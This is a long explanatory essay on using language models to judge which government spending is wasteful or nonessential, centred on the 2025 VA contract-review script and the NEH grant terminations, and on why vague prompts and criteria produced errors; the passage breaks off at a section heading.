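# Asking language models to judge which spending is wasteful or nonessential

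## What "waste" and "nonessential" leave undecided

In 2025, some US officials used language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help decide which spending to cut. An official gives the model a contract or grant description and asks whether the spending is wasteful, nonessential, or in some other category for cancellation. A model can process thousands of these documents in the time a person needs for a handful. But its answers depend on what the category means, and in two documented reviews that year, the instructions left the meaning largely open.

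ProPublica reported that in 2025 a model marked for cancellation several contracts that supply internet service to offices of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces. Would a person judge such a contract to be nonessential?

Whether an internet connection is essential depends on what it is needed for, who needs it, and how long they would be without it. A surgeon can finish an operation while the billing office's connection is down, but the office can't send a bill. A veteran waiting on a disability claim needs the claims office online, which mostly doesn't matter to a veteran with a broken wrist. Most offices can survive an afternoon without internet, but very few could survive a year. Two careful people could therefore give opposite answers about this contract without either being mistaken.

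A language model is a program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. The text it is given is the prompt. In a spending review, the prompt usually combines fixed instructions with the document to be judged, which changes with each item. The operator is the person or office that writes the instructions and uses the output. Classification means assigning each item one label from a fixed set, such as "keep" or "cancel", and flagging an item means marking it as a candidate for cancellation. The criterion is the test an item must meet to receive a label. If a prompt asks for one of two labels, the model will normally return one of them even if the question has no answer.

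Researchers call the trouble with the internet contract underspecification. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible." In the paper's example, a developer's prompt for a travel adviser sets a friendly tone and forbids bookings but doesn't mention visas. A reply to a tourist bound for China complies with the prompt whether or not it includes a visa reminder. "Flag nonessential contracts" has the same defect, because a run can flag the internet service or keep it and still follow the instruction.

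Yang and colleagues also point out that this matters much less to someone chatting with a model, who can look at a bad answer and ask again, than to a developer whose single prompt has to work across many situations. An operator with ten thousand contracts is in the developer's position.

### Five gaps

Several different things can be missing from an instruction like that one, and they don't all have the same remedy.

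The purpose may be unstated, as with the internet service. A contract to check medical bills for errors is another example. It does nothing for patients on the ward, but it helps the hospital a good deal in collecting what it is owed. Whether it is nonessential depends on whether the operator thinks the budget is for treatment or for keeping the hospital working.

Even if the operator names a purpose, such as "direct patient care," its boundary may still be unclear. The phrase covers nursing but not landscaping. ProPublica describes a harder case, a VA contract for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The mechanic never treats anyone, but someone may get hurt if a lift fails. Knowing these facts and agreeing on what hospitals are for doesn't settle whether the contract counts, because the phrase isn't precise enough. Somebody has to decide where the line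 goes, perhaps with a rule that equipment counts if it carries a patient's weight.

Waste is harder to judge when people disagree about the standard. For example, a county might pay $40 a ride to run a bus to a remote town that has no other public transport. The bus carries nine people a day. Two officials with the same figures could disagree about whether to keep it. One compares the $40 with the cost of a ride in the city and calls the route a waste. The other believes people without cars are owed some way of getting to a doctor, and calls the route one of the better things the county does.

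Facts about the item may also be missing. In an overview of waste, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2024), which audits federal spending for Congress, described an agency that spent more than $35 million over several years on software fines and licenses that nobody used. The agency knew little about what it had already bought or how often staff used it. A contract for those licenses would probably look ordinary. Reading it would not reveal the waste, because the evidence was in the usage records.

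More information closes this gap but doesn't settle which standard to use. Login records would quickly resolve the argument about the software. The two county officials, however, may well still disagree after seeing a passenger survey, a cost breakdown and a map, only in more detail. Facts can narrow their dispute, and if the bus turned out to run empty, both would presumably cancel it. Any disagreement that remains once the facts are known is about the standard, and can be resolved only if someone with the authority to choose a standard does so.

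The last gap is the cost of error, and operators seem especially prone to leaving it out, because it doesn't look like part of the definition. A classifier can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is an item flagged that should have been kept under the criterion the operator meant. A false negative is an item kept that should have been flagged. Call the cost of the first mistake F and the cost of the second N, and let p be the probability that the item really does meet the criterion. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × N. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice only when

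p > F / (F + N).

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50 percent. If wrongly ending the upkeep of the ceiling lifts would do twenty times the harm of paying for an unneeded year of it, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 percent. So two operators with the same definition of waste, the same facts and the same estimate of p can rightly reach opposite decisions if the harms differ. If a competent person checks every flagged item before anything is cancelled, F falls to roughly the cost of the checking, and it makes sense to flag much more freely. An instruction to "flag waste" leaves out both the relative harm of the two mistakes and what happens to flagged items.

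### What auditors mean by waste

Auditors have an official definition of "waste" in the Government Auditing Standards, which GAO publishes and which are known as the Yellow Book. According to GAO's *Yellow Book* page, the current edition is the 2024 revision, which took effect for performance audits beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

That revision, which Deschutes County (2024) reprinted in full for its audit committee, defines waste as "the act of using or expending resources carelessly, extravagantly, or to no purpose." Waste need not break the law and mainly involves mismanagement, inappropriate actions and inadequate oversight. The examples are travel and purchasing choices that go against existing policy or are needlessly expensive, and even these count as waste only "depending on the facts and circumstances."

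Of the three tests in that definition, "carelessly" concerns how somebody made the decision, "extravagantly" concerns the price relative to some idea of a normal price, and "to no purpose" concerns what the money was for. A contract seldom contains direct evidence of carelessness. It gives a price but rarely anything to compare it with, and nearly every contract states some purpose.

GAO goes on to write in the Yellow Book that "the determination of waste and abuse is subjective," and for that reason does not require auditors to carry out specific procedures to detect either one. This applies to both financial audits and performance audits, which examine how well a program works. Auditors who come across waste may consider whether and how to report it. GAO evidently did not think it could require every auditor to look for something on which competent auditors would disagree.

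When auditors write up a finding, the standards ask them to develop whichever of four elements the audit's objectives call for: criteria, condition, cause and effect. Criteria are the required or desired state of affairs, which auditors may take from a law, a contract, a benchmark or an agency's own policy. Condition is what the auditors found. Suppose an agency's policy is to buy economy fares (criterion), but an official flew first class (condition) because nobody checked bookings (cause), at an extra cost of $3,000 (effect). A reader can dispute any of these elements, but a reader told only that "this trip was wasteful" has no criterion to check the claim against.

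Official definitions of waste also differ, so an operator who writes "use the government's definition of waste" still leaves the model to choose one. GAO's overview refers to spending "without adequate purpose," while the Yellow Book's phrase is "to no purpose." A training course of slight benefit, bought carefully at a fair price, has a purpose, so it isn't waste under the Yellow Book's wording. Whether that purpose is adequate is open to the same argument as the bus. The Environmental Protection Agency's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General, defines waste as taxpayers failing to get reasonable value for money because of an inappropriate act or omission. The training course probably isn't waste under that definition, since nobody did anything inappropriate.

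People often confuse waste with fraud, abuse and improper payments, but the four differ enough that a review aimed at one will mostly miss the others. GAO (2026) defines fraud as obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation. The Yellow Book defines abuse as behavior that falls short of what a prudent person would think reasonable and necessary in business, such as a manager having staff run personal errands. An improper payment is one that, under the legal rules that apply to it, should not have been made or was made in the wrong amount.

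The best-known figure is for improper payments. GAO's *Improper Payments* report of April 2026 puts federal agencies' estimates for fiscal year 2025 at about $186 billion, up about $24 billion from the previous year, largely because some programs reported estimates they had not reported the year before. The total combines several kinds of error, so it does not measure waste. About $153 billion was overpayments. Another $14.3 billion was payments that agencies could not confirm as right or wrong, usually because they lacked the paperwork. About $10 billion was underpayments, where people got less than the law entitled them to. The remaining $8.4 billion went to recipients who were entitled to it, but the payment process broke a rule. The total also omits some programs, including Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main federal cash-welfare program. The Committee for Responsible Federal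 Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* cautions that fixing all improper payments would save only a fraction of the total.

In April 2024, GAO estimated that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year directly to fraud. The wide range reflects how little fraud anyone can observe directly. None of these documents gives a comparable official total for waste, as one might expect for a quantity that GAO calls subjective. Money can also be wasted without fraud or an improper payment. In the internet contract, for example, the supplier may be honest and the agency may pay the correct bill on time, but the money is still wasted if the office closed last spring and the line serves an empty building.

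### How shutdown law made "essential" usable

US law has a well-developed example of an official turning "essential" into a test that staff could apply. The Antideficiency Act bars federal agencies from taking on obligations when Congress has not provided the money, except in emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property. For most of the Act's history, agencies did not think it required them to close. According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal agency had generally ceased operations over a funding lapse before the Carter administration. In 1980 Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti advised that agencies without funding must, in general, stop work, so someone had to decide which work could continue.

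In the Department of Justice's *Authority for the Continuance of Government Functions During a Temporary Lapse* (1981), Civiletti concluded that an agency may keep employees working under the emergency exception if their function has a "reasonable and articulable connection" to the safety of human life or the protection of property. There must also be some reasonable likelihood that delaying the function would compromise one or the other "in some degree."

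This standard answers the questions raised about the internet contract. "Essential" means essential to life and property for the length of the lapse, because the harm has to come from delay. The word "articulable" adds a burden of proof, since an official has to be able to state the connection. The boundary is still somewhat soft, and Civiletti accepted that. He offered general principles and left their precise application to the circumstances of each lapse. But two officials who disagree about a function are at least applying the same test.

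Congress tightened the exception in 1990, so that ongoing, regular functions of government qualify only if suspending them would imminently threaten life or property. In a 1995 opinion, the Department of Justice adjusted its test to match, replacing "in some degree" with "in some significant degree." Current personnel guidance mostly avoids the word "essential" and calls the employees who stay at work "excepted," which is more accurate.

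Some work continues during a shutdown for reasons unrelated to emergencies. Civiletti concluded that staff could keep administering benefits such as old-age insurance because the benefits themselves were not funded by one-year appropriations. Other work continues because a statute expressly allows it or because the President's constitutional duties require it. So a list of who keeps working is a poor guide to which programs matter most.

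The shutdown test is an even worse guide to what the government could permanently do without. The test works because it covers only a temporary delay. Federal funding lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and afterwards GAO let federal audit organizations postpone a deadline for their new quality-management systems until March 2026, but it still required the work. An operator who used the test to find permanent cuts would flag most research, auditing and planning, because they can stop for six weeks without anyone dying.

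### Contested words and vague ones

Civiletti could stipulate what "essential" meant. Whether an operator can do the same for "waste" depends on in what way the word is unclear. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that disputes over certain words, such as art, democracy and social justice, don't come from confusion and can't be settled by a dictionary. Such a word is a term of praise for an achievement with several parts, which people weigh differently. Its meaning can shift as circumstances change, and each side keeps defending its own use while knowing that others contest it. Gallie added that the rivals trace their versions back to a shared exemplar, and that the competition may even improve the thing they are arguing about.

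A vague word is a smaller problem. "Tall" has clear cases and borderline cases with no sharp line between them, but hardly anyone has a stake in where the line goes. A theme park that needs a minimum height for a ride can pick one, and the rule works even though the exact height is a little arbitrary.

"Nonessential" is mostly of this second kind. Its meaning is incomplete until somebody specifies the purpose and the period, and even then some cases are borderline, as the ceiling lifts show. A rule can handle both problems. The same is true of "direct patient care," and of "extravagant" where an agency's travel policy includes prices.

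"Waste" has an undisputed sense and a disputed one. Everyone would agree that licenses nobody uses are waste. But the word can also mean "not worth what it costs the public," which makes it the negative of program value, meaning what a program is worth to the public judged against its purpose and other uses of the money. Program value comes close to Gallie's description. It is a term of praise with several parts (who benefits, how much, how fairly, at what price), and people who weigh those parts differently know that they do. The fit is imperfect because there is no exemplary budget that all sides revere. Still, an operator who defines waste in this sense has taken a side in the argument. That may be entirely legitimate for an elected government, but the operator should expect opponents to recognize it as taking a side.

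The VA instructions also left "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) undefined, and the term is both contested and vague. People disagree deeply about what equity means as an ideal. But an official using "DEI" only as a label for sorting contracts could set its scope by listing the activities it covers, without settling any question about justice.

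## The Veterans Affairs contract review of 2025

On February 26, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14222, which gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants and to end or change them where appropriate. According to National Law Review, agencies had to consult the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group in the administration that Elon Musk then ran. The order required agency heads to act "to reduce overall federal spending," as quoted by Fierce Healthcare, or to move money to promote efficiency and the President's policies. This test was loose because nearly every cancellation reduces spending and would therefore pass.

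The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had roughly 90,000 contracts worth more than $67 billion. Reviewing them all in 30 days would require reviewing about 3,000 a day. According to The Spokesman-Review, DOGE told the VA secretary, Doug Collins, to cut 10 percent of the $67 billion, the share DOGE estimated to be waste. Reviewers therefore had a target for how much waste to find before they had gone through the contracts.

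Cancellations had started before the order. On February 21, contracting staff received a list of 1,049 contract actions (a contract, or a single order under one) and had less than 11 hours to review them and report back, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), which summarizes a later report by the VA's inspector general. Within days, Collins celebrated $2 billion in savings on contracts for things like slides and meeting minutes. The next day, the department began to reverse some of the cancellations, ABC News reported in *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities*.

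Employees who wanted to save a contract had little space or time to justify it. ProPublica (2025) obtained an internal email that limited each justification to 255 characters, and one employee recalled having just a few hours to respond. Both limits predate the AI script. A character limit that short favors contracts with an obvious link to a patient. The two sentences in the ceiling-lift contract that explain what the lifts are for would have fit, at about 190 characters, but a cancer registry, which collects information about patients' treatment for later analysis, takes more explaining.

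Sahil Lavingia, the software engineer who wrote the script, joined DOGE's team at the VA on March 17. He had founded Gumroad, a small e-commerce company, but had no experience in health care or government and no formal training in AI. He finished a first version of the script the next day, using AI to help write the code, and spent the rest of his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them. He called contracts that could be cut "munchable." He told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in the time allowed, and that even with code "it's not really possible."

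### Two passes over the first few pages

The script ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, both times supplying only the first 10,000 characters of the file, or the first few pages. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. ProPublica notes that OpenAI then had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text.

In the first pass, the model filled in ten fields, including the supplier's name, a description of the work and the total value, and wrote "Not found" where it had no answer. In the second, it judged whether the contract was munchable. Both passes began with the same general instructions, so the prompt included directions about DEI and "soft services" even when the model was only filling in fields.

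ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the instructions for the second pass. At their center is a ladder:

- Level 0 is direct patient care, with a bedside nurse as the example. Keep.
- Level 1 is necessary consultants whose work VA staff can't take over. Keep.
- Level 2 and above is anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care." Munchable.

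Under two more rules, any DEI contract and any service that the VA's own employees could easily provide counted as "munchable". Lavingia also included lists of exceptions, soft services and work that would be easy to bring in-house, along with some corrections of past errors and a fuller account of patient care.

### What the wording left open

"Direct patient care" is the most clearly defined phrase in the prompt. Lavingia listed examples such as physical examinations, giving medication, supplying wheelchairs and prosthetics, and maintaining critical medical equipment. But the model still had to determine which equipment is "critical" and which therapies have "proven efficacy," and the opening pages of a contract seldom contain evidence about either.

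The larger gap is that a test built around bedside care gives the VA's work on disability claims and benefits no clear place. The prompt does protect benefits work under indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity (IDIQ) contracts, which let an agency order as much as it turns out to need. It told the model to consider terminating these contracts if the service was not "core medical/benefits." The ladder for ordinary contracts has no such protection, so a contract to help process disability claims could be safe or munchable depending on whether it was an IDIQ contract.

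"Multiple layers removed" requires the model to count the layers between a contract and the patient, but Lavingia didn't define a layer. If a mechanic services a lift that moves a patient, the mechanic's work could be one layer removed or two. An internet line carries a records system that a nurse reads before giving a drug, and that chain could be divided into two steps or five. The three levels also leave out contracts that are one step from the patient but aren't consulting, such as repairing the boiler that heats a ward, so the model has to assign them to a higher or lower level.

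The rule about in-house work depends on whether VA staff could "easily" take over a service. Judging that mostly requires facts that a contract doesn't contain, such as who works at the VA, what they can do and whether they have time. Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that it also takes a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and available staff. The prompt's list of easily insourced work includes call centers, basic IT support, training and event planning. Coglianese thought that such services are often cheaper to buy, and that bringing them in-house could draw staff away from patients. The VA also had a hiring freeze at the time, and the administration was aiming to cut around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 employees. Lavingia accepted that some of these jobs might be better left to contractors.

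The prompt defined "soft services" by a list of 23 entries, with no test for what else belongs. Some entries, such as "Technology guides and alerts services," are so narrow that they look as if they came from particular contracts, while "Consulting & Research Services" could cover a fair part of what a hospital system buys. Another entry is support for initiatives "like PACT Act," a 2022 law that extended care and benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances. The prompt therefore put work that carries out an act of Congress in the same category as product catalogs. A model given only the label and the list must guess whether a new kind of contract belongs, because the prompt doesn't state what the entries have in common.

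"Non-Performing/Non-Essential Contracts" appears near the end of that list. The term "non-essential" is circular here, since the review was meant to identify nonessential contracts. "Non-performing" can't be judged from a contract's text, because the parties sign the contract before the supplier begins the work.

Only one instruction concerned value for money. For maintenance contracts, the model was to consider whether the price "appears reasonable" and flag it if it seemed excessive, but the prompt included no prices for comparison. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, said this task "is hard for a human to figure out."

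DEI was also undefined, but this did little damage because the model flagged very few contracts on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract are unlikely to contain information about DEI, so the limit on how much the model read may have hidden the effect of the missing definition.

In the published prompt, Lavingia never compared the harm of cancelling a needed contract with the harm of paying for an unneeded one. He told the model to "be more aggressive about termination" for IDIQ contracts outside core medical and benefits work. The section headed as clarifications of past errors also favored cancellation. Its three items, numbered 2 to 4, each added something to the munchable category: managing the life cycle of drugs, backup administrative roles, and extensions of renovation contracts without a direct tie to patient care. Lavingia thought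 the section probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague had found an earlier version not aggressive enough. He guessed that item 1 was missing because he had disagreed with it.

The long list of exceptions for audits might also have come from earlier mistakes, in which case someone did once revise the prompt to fix wrongly flagged contracts. But if an operator looks only for contracts the model should have flagged but didn't, each revision adds flags, and nobody learns how many of the existing ones are wrong.

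### Instructions that conflict

Some of the prompt's instructions conflict. Lavingia told the model to keep contracts for the "maintenance of critical medical equipment" and to munch "healthcare technology management," which is what hospitals call the department or profession that maintains medical equipment. A contract to service an MRI scanner meets both descriptions.

Other parts of the prompt have the same problem. IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care is protected, but data management is "munchable," and a system that holds patients' records does both jobs. "Monitoring and assessing patient responses" counts as care, while "follow-up services" count as soft. The prompt also protects necessary consultants but not consulting services. One line tells the model to distinguish medical support from psychosocial support, but as Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor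 at the University of Michigan, noted, the prompt doesn't specify which to keep. That is a serious omission for an agency that runs suicide-prevention programs.

Lawyers resolve conflicts like these by convention, such as letting a specific rule override a general one. The prompt suggests an order of priority only once, with the heading "IMPORTANT EXCEPTIONS" above the protected audits and inspections. Elsewhere, it didn't specify which line took priority, so the model could follow different lines for different contracts.

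### What the model produced

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also gave a short reason for each answer, though the stated reason may not be what produced the answer. Nearly all the reasons contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care," and about a third included the claim that VA staff could do the work.

The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, an error of nearly a thousandfold. In some cases the script had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model had used an irrelevant number from the page. Adding up the values would have exposed the problem, because they came to about $37 billion, more than half of what the VA said its entire portfolio was worth.

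By June 2025, ProPublica had confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device that researchers used to develop cancer treatments. Others paid for blood-sample analysis in a research project and for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The total may be higher, because the VA wouldn't provide details of what it had cancelled. The VA may also have cancelled these contracts for reasons other than their being on the list.

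Three of the flags are worth following from the text to the rationale.

The model described one of the internet contracts as an IT infrastructure service "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and added that VA staff could probably do the work. The description is a fair application of a vague phrase, but the claim about staff is wrong on any ordinary view. A hospital's IT staff can run its network but can't easily replace the company that connects it to the internet. The model had combined the two most influential rules in the prompt, and apparently neither the word "easily" nor the protection for healthcare IT changed the result.

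Lavingia had listed "medical billing and coding compliance audits" among the exceptions, along with sixteen other kinds of audit, review and inspection, but the model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts. In one rationale it described the services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" and then classed them as a soft service. The prompt's test was how close the work was to a patient, not whether the VA needed it, so the model could describe work as "essential" and still label the contract "munchable".

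For the ceiling lift contract, the model marked every field "not found." Its rationale noted the lack of evidence of clinical support, went on "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services," and concluded that the contract was munchable. The contract describes the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients" that staff must maintain and inspect, which is very close to the prompt's wording for equipment to be kept. That passage may have come after the 10,000th character, or the file may have come through garbled. Either way, the prompt had no label for "can't tell." Its only neutral answer, "N/A," was for contract modifications. The model took the lack of evidence of patient care to mean that the contract did not involve any.

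### Errors of reading and errors of criterion

These failures have different causes, and a better model would fix only some of them. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving two competent VA managers the full contract and the prompt. If the managers would agree with each other but not with the model, the model misread something. If they would disagree with each other, the criterion is at fault.

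The $34 million values are reading errors, and the ceiling-lift flag most likely is too. A strong model of late 2026 would avoid most such errors because it can process a whole contract and find the right figure. Many could have been avoided even in 2025 without a better model, since ordinary code could have looked up contract values in USASpending, a public database.

A stronger model would probably also apply the exception for billing audits, and it would be unlikely to suggest that VA staff could supply their own internet connection. But it would have no better basis for counting layers. It would still need other prices to judge whether a price was reasonable, and staffing records to judge who could take on extra work. It would also still have to choose between two instructions that apply equally well to the MRI contract. It might point out the conflict, which would help if the operator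 had allowed such an answer and someone read it.

On some contracts a stronger model would do more harm, because it would follow the prompt more reliably. Lavingia listed "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services" among the soft services, which fairly describes the work of cancer registrars, who find cases, summarize the records and follow patients over time. A model that read every page of a registry contract perfectly would therefore have had a clear instruction to flag it. Hospital staff warned in internal emails about the loss of registry contracts, and ProPublica reported that DOGE had marked one for immediate termination. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the VA had cancelled or cut back four registry contracts. It isn't known whether the script played a part in any of those decisions.

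### The case for the script

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said he listed the munchable contracts above the rest and gave the list to VA employees. He also said that no contract ended without human review and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. If that checking was sound, flagging contracts freely was reasonable, because a wrong flag would only waste a reviewer's time.

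The VA made the same argument more strongly. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent." In a statement ProPublica quotes, he said decisions resulted from "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" that included the career experts responsible for each contract. The department had announced in March, before the script existed, that those experts could stop a cancellation they thought would harm veterans.

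How well this worked depended on how much time the reviewers had and what they were checking for. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The department also used several tests for which contracts to keep. The email with the 255-character limit asked staff to show that a contract was essential to the health system's "statutory purposes," including healthcare support. A VA questionnaire described by Bureaucracy Times asked whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, needed skills the VA couldn't hire, or was merely administrative support. Kasperowicz said in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) that the VA would keep contracts that directly support veterans or provide something it can't do itself, and would typically cancel those that are "wasteful, duplicative" or within its own staff's abilities.

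An internet contract passes the email's test because hospitals need the connection to provide care, and it passes Kasperowicz's test because the VA can't do the work itself. The questionnaire could support either answer, and the model flagged the contract under the prompt. A reviewer who applied Kasperowicz's test would have caught the mistake, but one who checked only whether the model had followed the prompt might have missed it. The record of human reviewers checking a machine's suggestions gives some reason for caution about lists that arrive already sorted.

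Lavingia also deserves credit for publishing a version of the code in late March on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. He says Musk approved this. Outsiders could examine the criterion word by word only because he had written it down, which an official cancelling contracts by instinct would not have done. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) recounts that ProPublica's reporters also had a copy of the code from a source, together with results. Lavingia seems to have lost his position because of his openness. According to The Public's Radio, DOGE revoked his access on May 9, less than two months after he started, and he attributes this to having spoken publicly about the work.

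Contractors also read the code. Lavingia said that a few messaged him to ask why they had lost a contract or how to avoid losing one. He thought this was good, and suppliers surely have some right to know the rules. But the easiest way to respond to a prompt like this one is to change the contract's description without changing the work. A supplier who knew that the model received only the first 10,000 characters, and that its judgment depended on "direct patient care," could put that phrase on page one. A criterion that depended on facts outside the contract, such as usage records, would be harder to satisfy by rewording.

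### What investigators found later

In June 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. In their letter, published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), they asked specifically about the use of AI, the instructions Lavingia had received and whether anyone had approved the code. The committee's minority staff had counted more than 650 terminations in federal databases between January 20 and May 30, and judged that most were for services to veterans or for critical operations. Washington Technology reported in *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025) that Blumenthal favored cutting waste at the VA but wanted it done "thoughtfully and factually," without AI picking out keywords.

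The inspector general reported in September 2026 that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, and that those 435 were worth about $1.1 billion. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the VA had reinstated the other 1,775 or had never terminated them in this way. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) notes that the department had at first reported $120.9 billion. That is well above the $67 billion it had given as the value of all its contracts. One contract action, which the VA had reported to Congress at more than $21 billion, was worth about $74 million. The inspector general traced the wrong values to a faulty dashboard and to officials who didn't know contracting terms. The language model had also misread contract values by a factor of several hundred.

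The VA's lists also misapplied the word "terminated," which is much easier to define than "nonessential." In July 2025 the department told Congress that it had terminated, or was terminating, 1,667 contracts. The inspector general found that it had terminated 366, of which it later reinstated 17. Most of the others on the list were supply orders that had ended on schedule, including orders for wheelchair ramps, artificial limbs and surgical implants. An official told the investigators that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended."

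The report was less critical of the contracting staff, who generally followed the rules for ending contracts despite severe deadlines, as Heckman (2026) reports in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*. Those rules cover the procedure for ending a contract, so following them doesn't show that the contract should have been ended. VA officials maintained that the terminations had "no negative impact."

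None of these figures separates the contracts that the script flagged from those that officials chose in other ways. GAO (2026) examined only how DOGE had calculated and disclosed its claimed savings across the government. The two dozen cancellations that ProPublica matched to the list in June 2025 are still the best available measure of how many flagged contracts were canceled.

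## The humanities grant review of 2025 and the court ruling

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy, including books, archives, museum exhibits and documentaries. In the first three days of April 2025, DOGE ended 97 percent of the NEH's active grants, according to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). That came to more than 1,400 awards worth over $100 million.

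Two DOGE employees chose the grants, partly with ChatGPT. Their review is better documented than the VA's because grantees sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. Judge McMahon ordered it to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more, including the prompt and the spreadsheets. Both men testified under oath. On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees. The *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* is the fullest account of the review.

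### Expert review and staff ratings

An application to the NEH normally goes to a panel of outside experts, then to staff, who make a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the NEH's chair and 26 private citizens, then reviews the application, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs had followed the Council more than 90 percent of the time because they trusted the expert review. He could recall the agency ending only "a couple" of grants early in his roughly two decades there, and in the cases he remembered, the grantee had broken the terms.

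The experts had a statute to work from, in which Congress listed what the money is for. That includes work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of the country's heritage, and the law names minority and tribal cultures among its examples. A reviewer applying it would favor a project for some of the features that counted against it in 2025.

In 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology," and NEH leaders had staff review every grant since January 2021. Staff rated each grant high, medium, low or not applicable, based on how closely it seemed to relate to those subjects. The orders didn't define DEI, as the American Historical Association pointed out, so staff had to use their own understanding of it. But they knew the field, and they could rate a weak connection as low. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, testified that the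 purpose was to find grants for possible termination, though the ratings alone did not terminate any.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders on March 12. Neither had worked in government, managed grants or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

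The two men used the staff ratings as a starting point. Fox marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI, according to the list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs. This dropped the distinctions in the staff's rating scale. For one of these grants, the entire rationale in the American Historical Association's *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026) is "NEH identified DEI involvement."

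Fox then used ChatGPT to go through grants that NEH staff had marked not applicable. He testified that he wanted to "isolate" additional grants "to terminate." On March 19, 2025, he sent NEH leaders an email, *NEH Grants*, listing grants that DOGE had flagged even though their staff had marked them not applicable.

### One question, asked 1,162 times

By ACLS's count, Fox submitted 1,162 grant descriptions, each with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to respond "factually" in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Unlike the VA script, the prompt had no long lists of examples and exceptions, so the model had only a few words to guide its answers.

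The phrase "at all" sets the lowest possible standard, because a single word in a description can meet it, whatever the project is mainly about. Civiletti's shutdown test at least required a reasonable connection to something specific, while Fox asked for any connection to a term he left undefined.

Fox admitted that he hadn't given ChatGPT a definition of DEI and was unsure how it understood the term. The people involved in the review didn't share a definition either. Asked how he decided what counted as a minority, Fox answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender." He considered a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, to be DEI because it was "focused on a singular race." McDonald disagreed. He also testified that he had no basis for thinking the money for another grant would "advance a particular social or political point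 of view" of the kind he associated with DEI.

Fox's meaning covers the history of almost any people, while McDonald's seems to cover only advocacy. Nobody reading the spreadsheet could have told whether the model used one of these meanings, used another, or switched from one grant to the next.

Requiring a "Yes" or "No" removed the distinction between a strong connection and a trivial one, which the staff scale had kept. It also left the model no way to answer that a description had too little detail to judge. Because a language model writes its text in order, the explanation came after the answer and mostly had to fit it.

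A limit of 120 characters leaves room for about 20 words, enough to name a link to DEI but not to weigh it against the rest of a project. Some of the model's explanations ran past 150 characters anyway. According to ACLS, the prompt ended by telling the model not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description," but both appear in answers that the judge quoted. Perhaps Fox added that sentence partway through. If he didn't, the model was ignoring simple instructions about form, and a spreadsheet formula would have caught the violations.

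The model received only the short project description in the NEH's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh didn't read the applications or the experts' reviews. Cavanaugh called the descriptions "thorough." A description might be enough to apply Fox's meaning of DEI, since it usually names the people a project is about, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a project promotes a point of view.

### How many grants the model flagged

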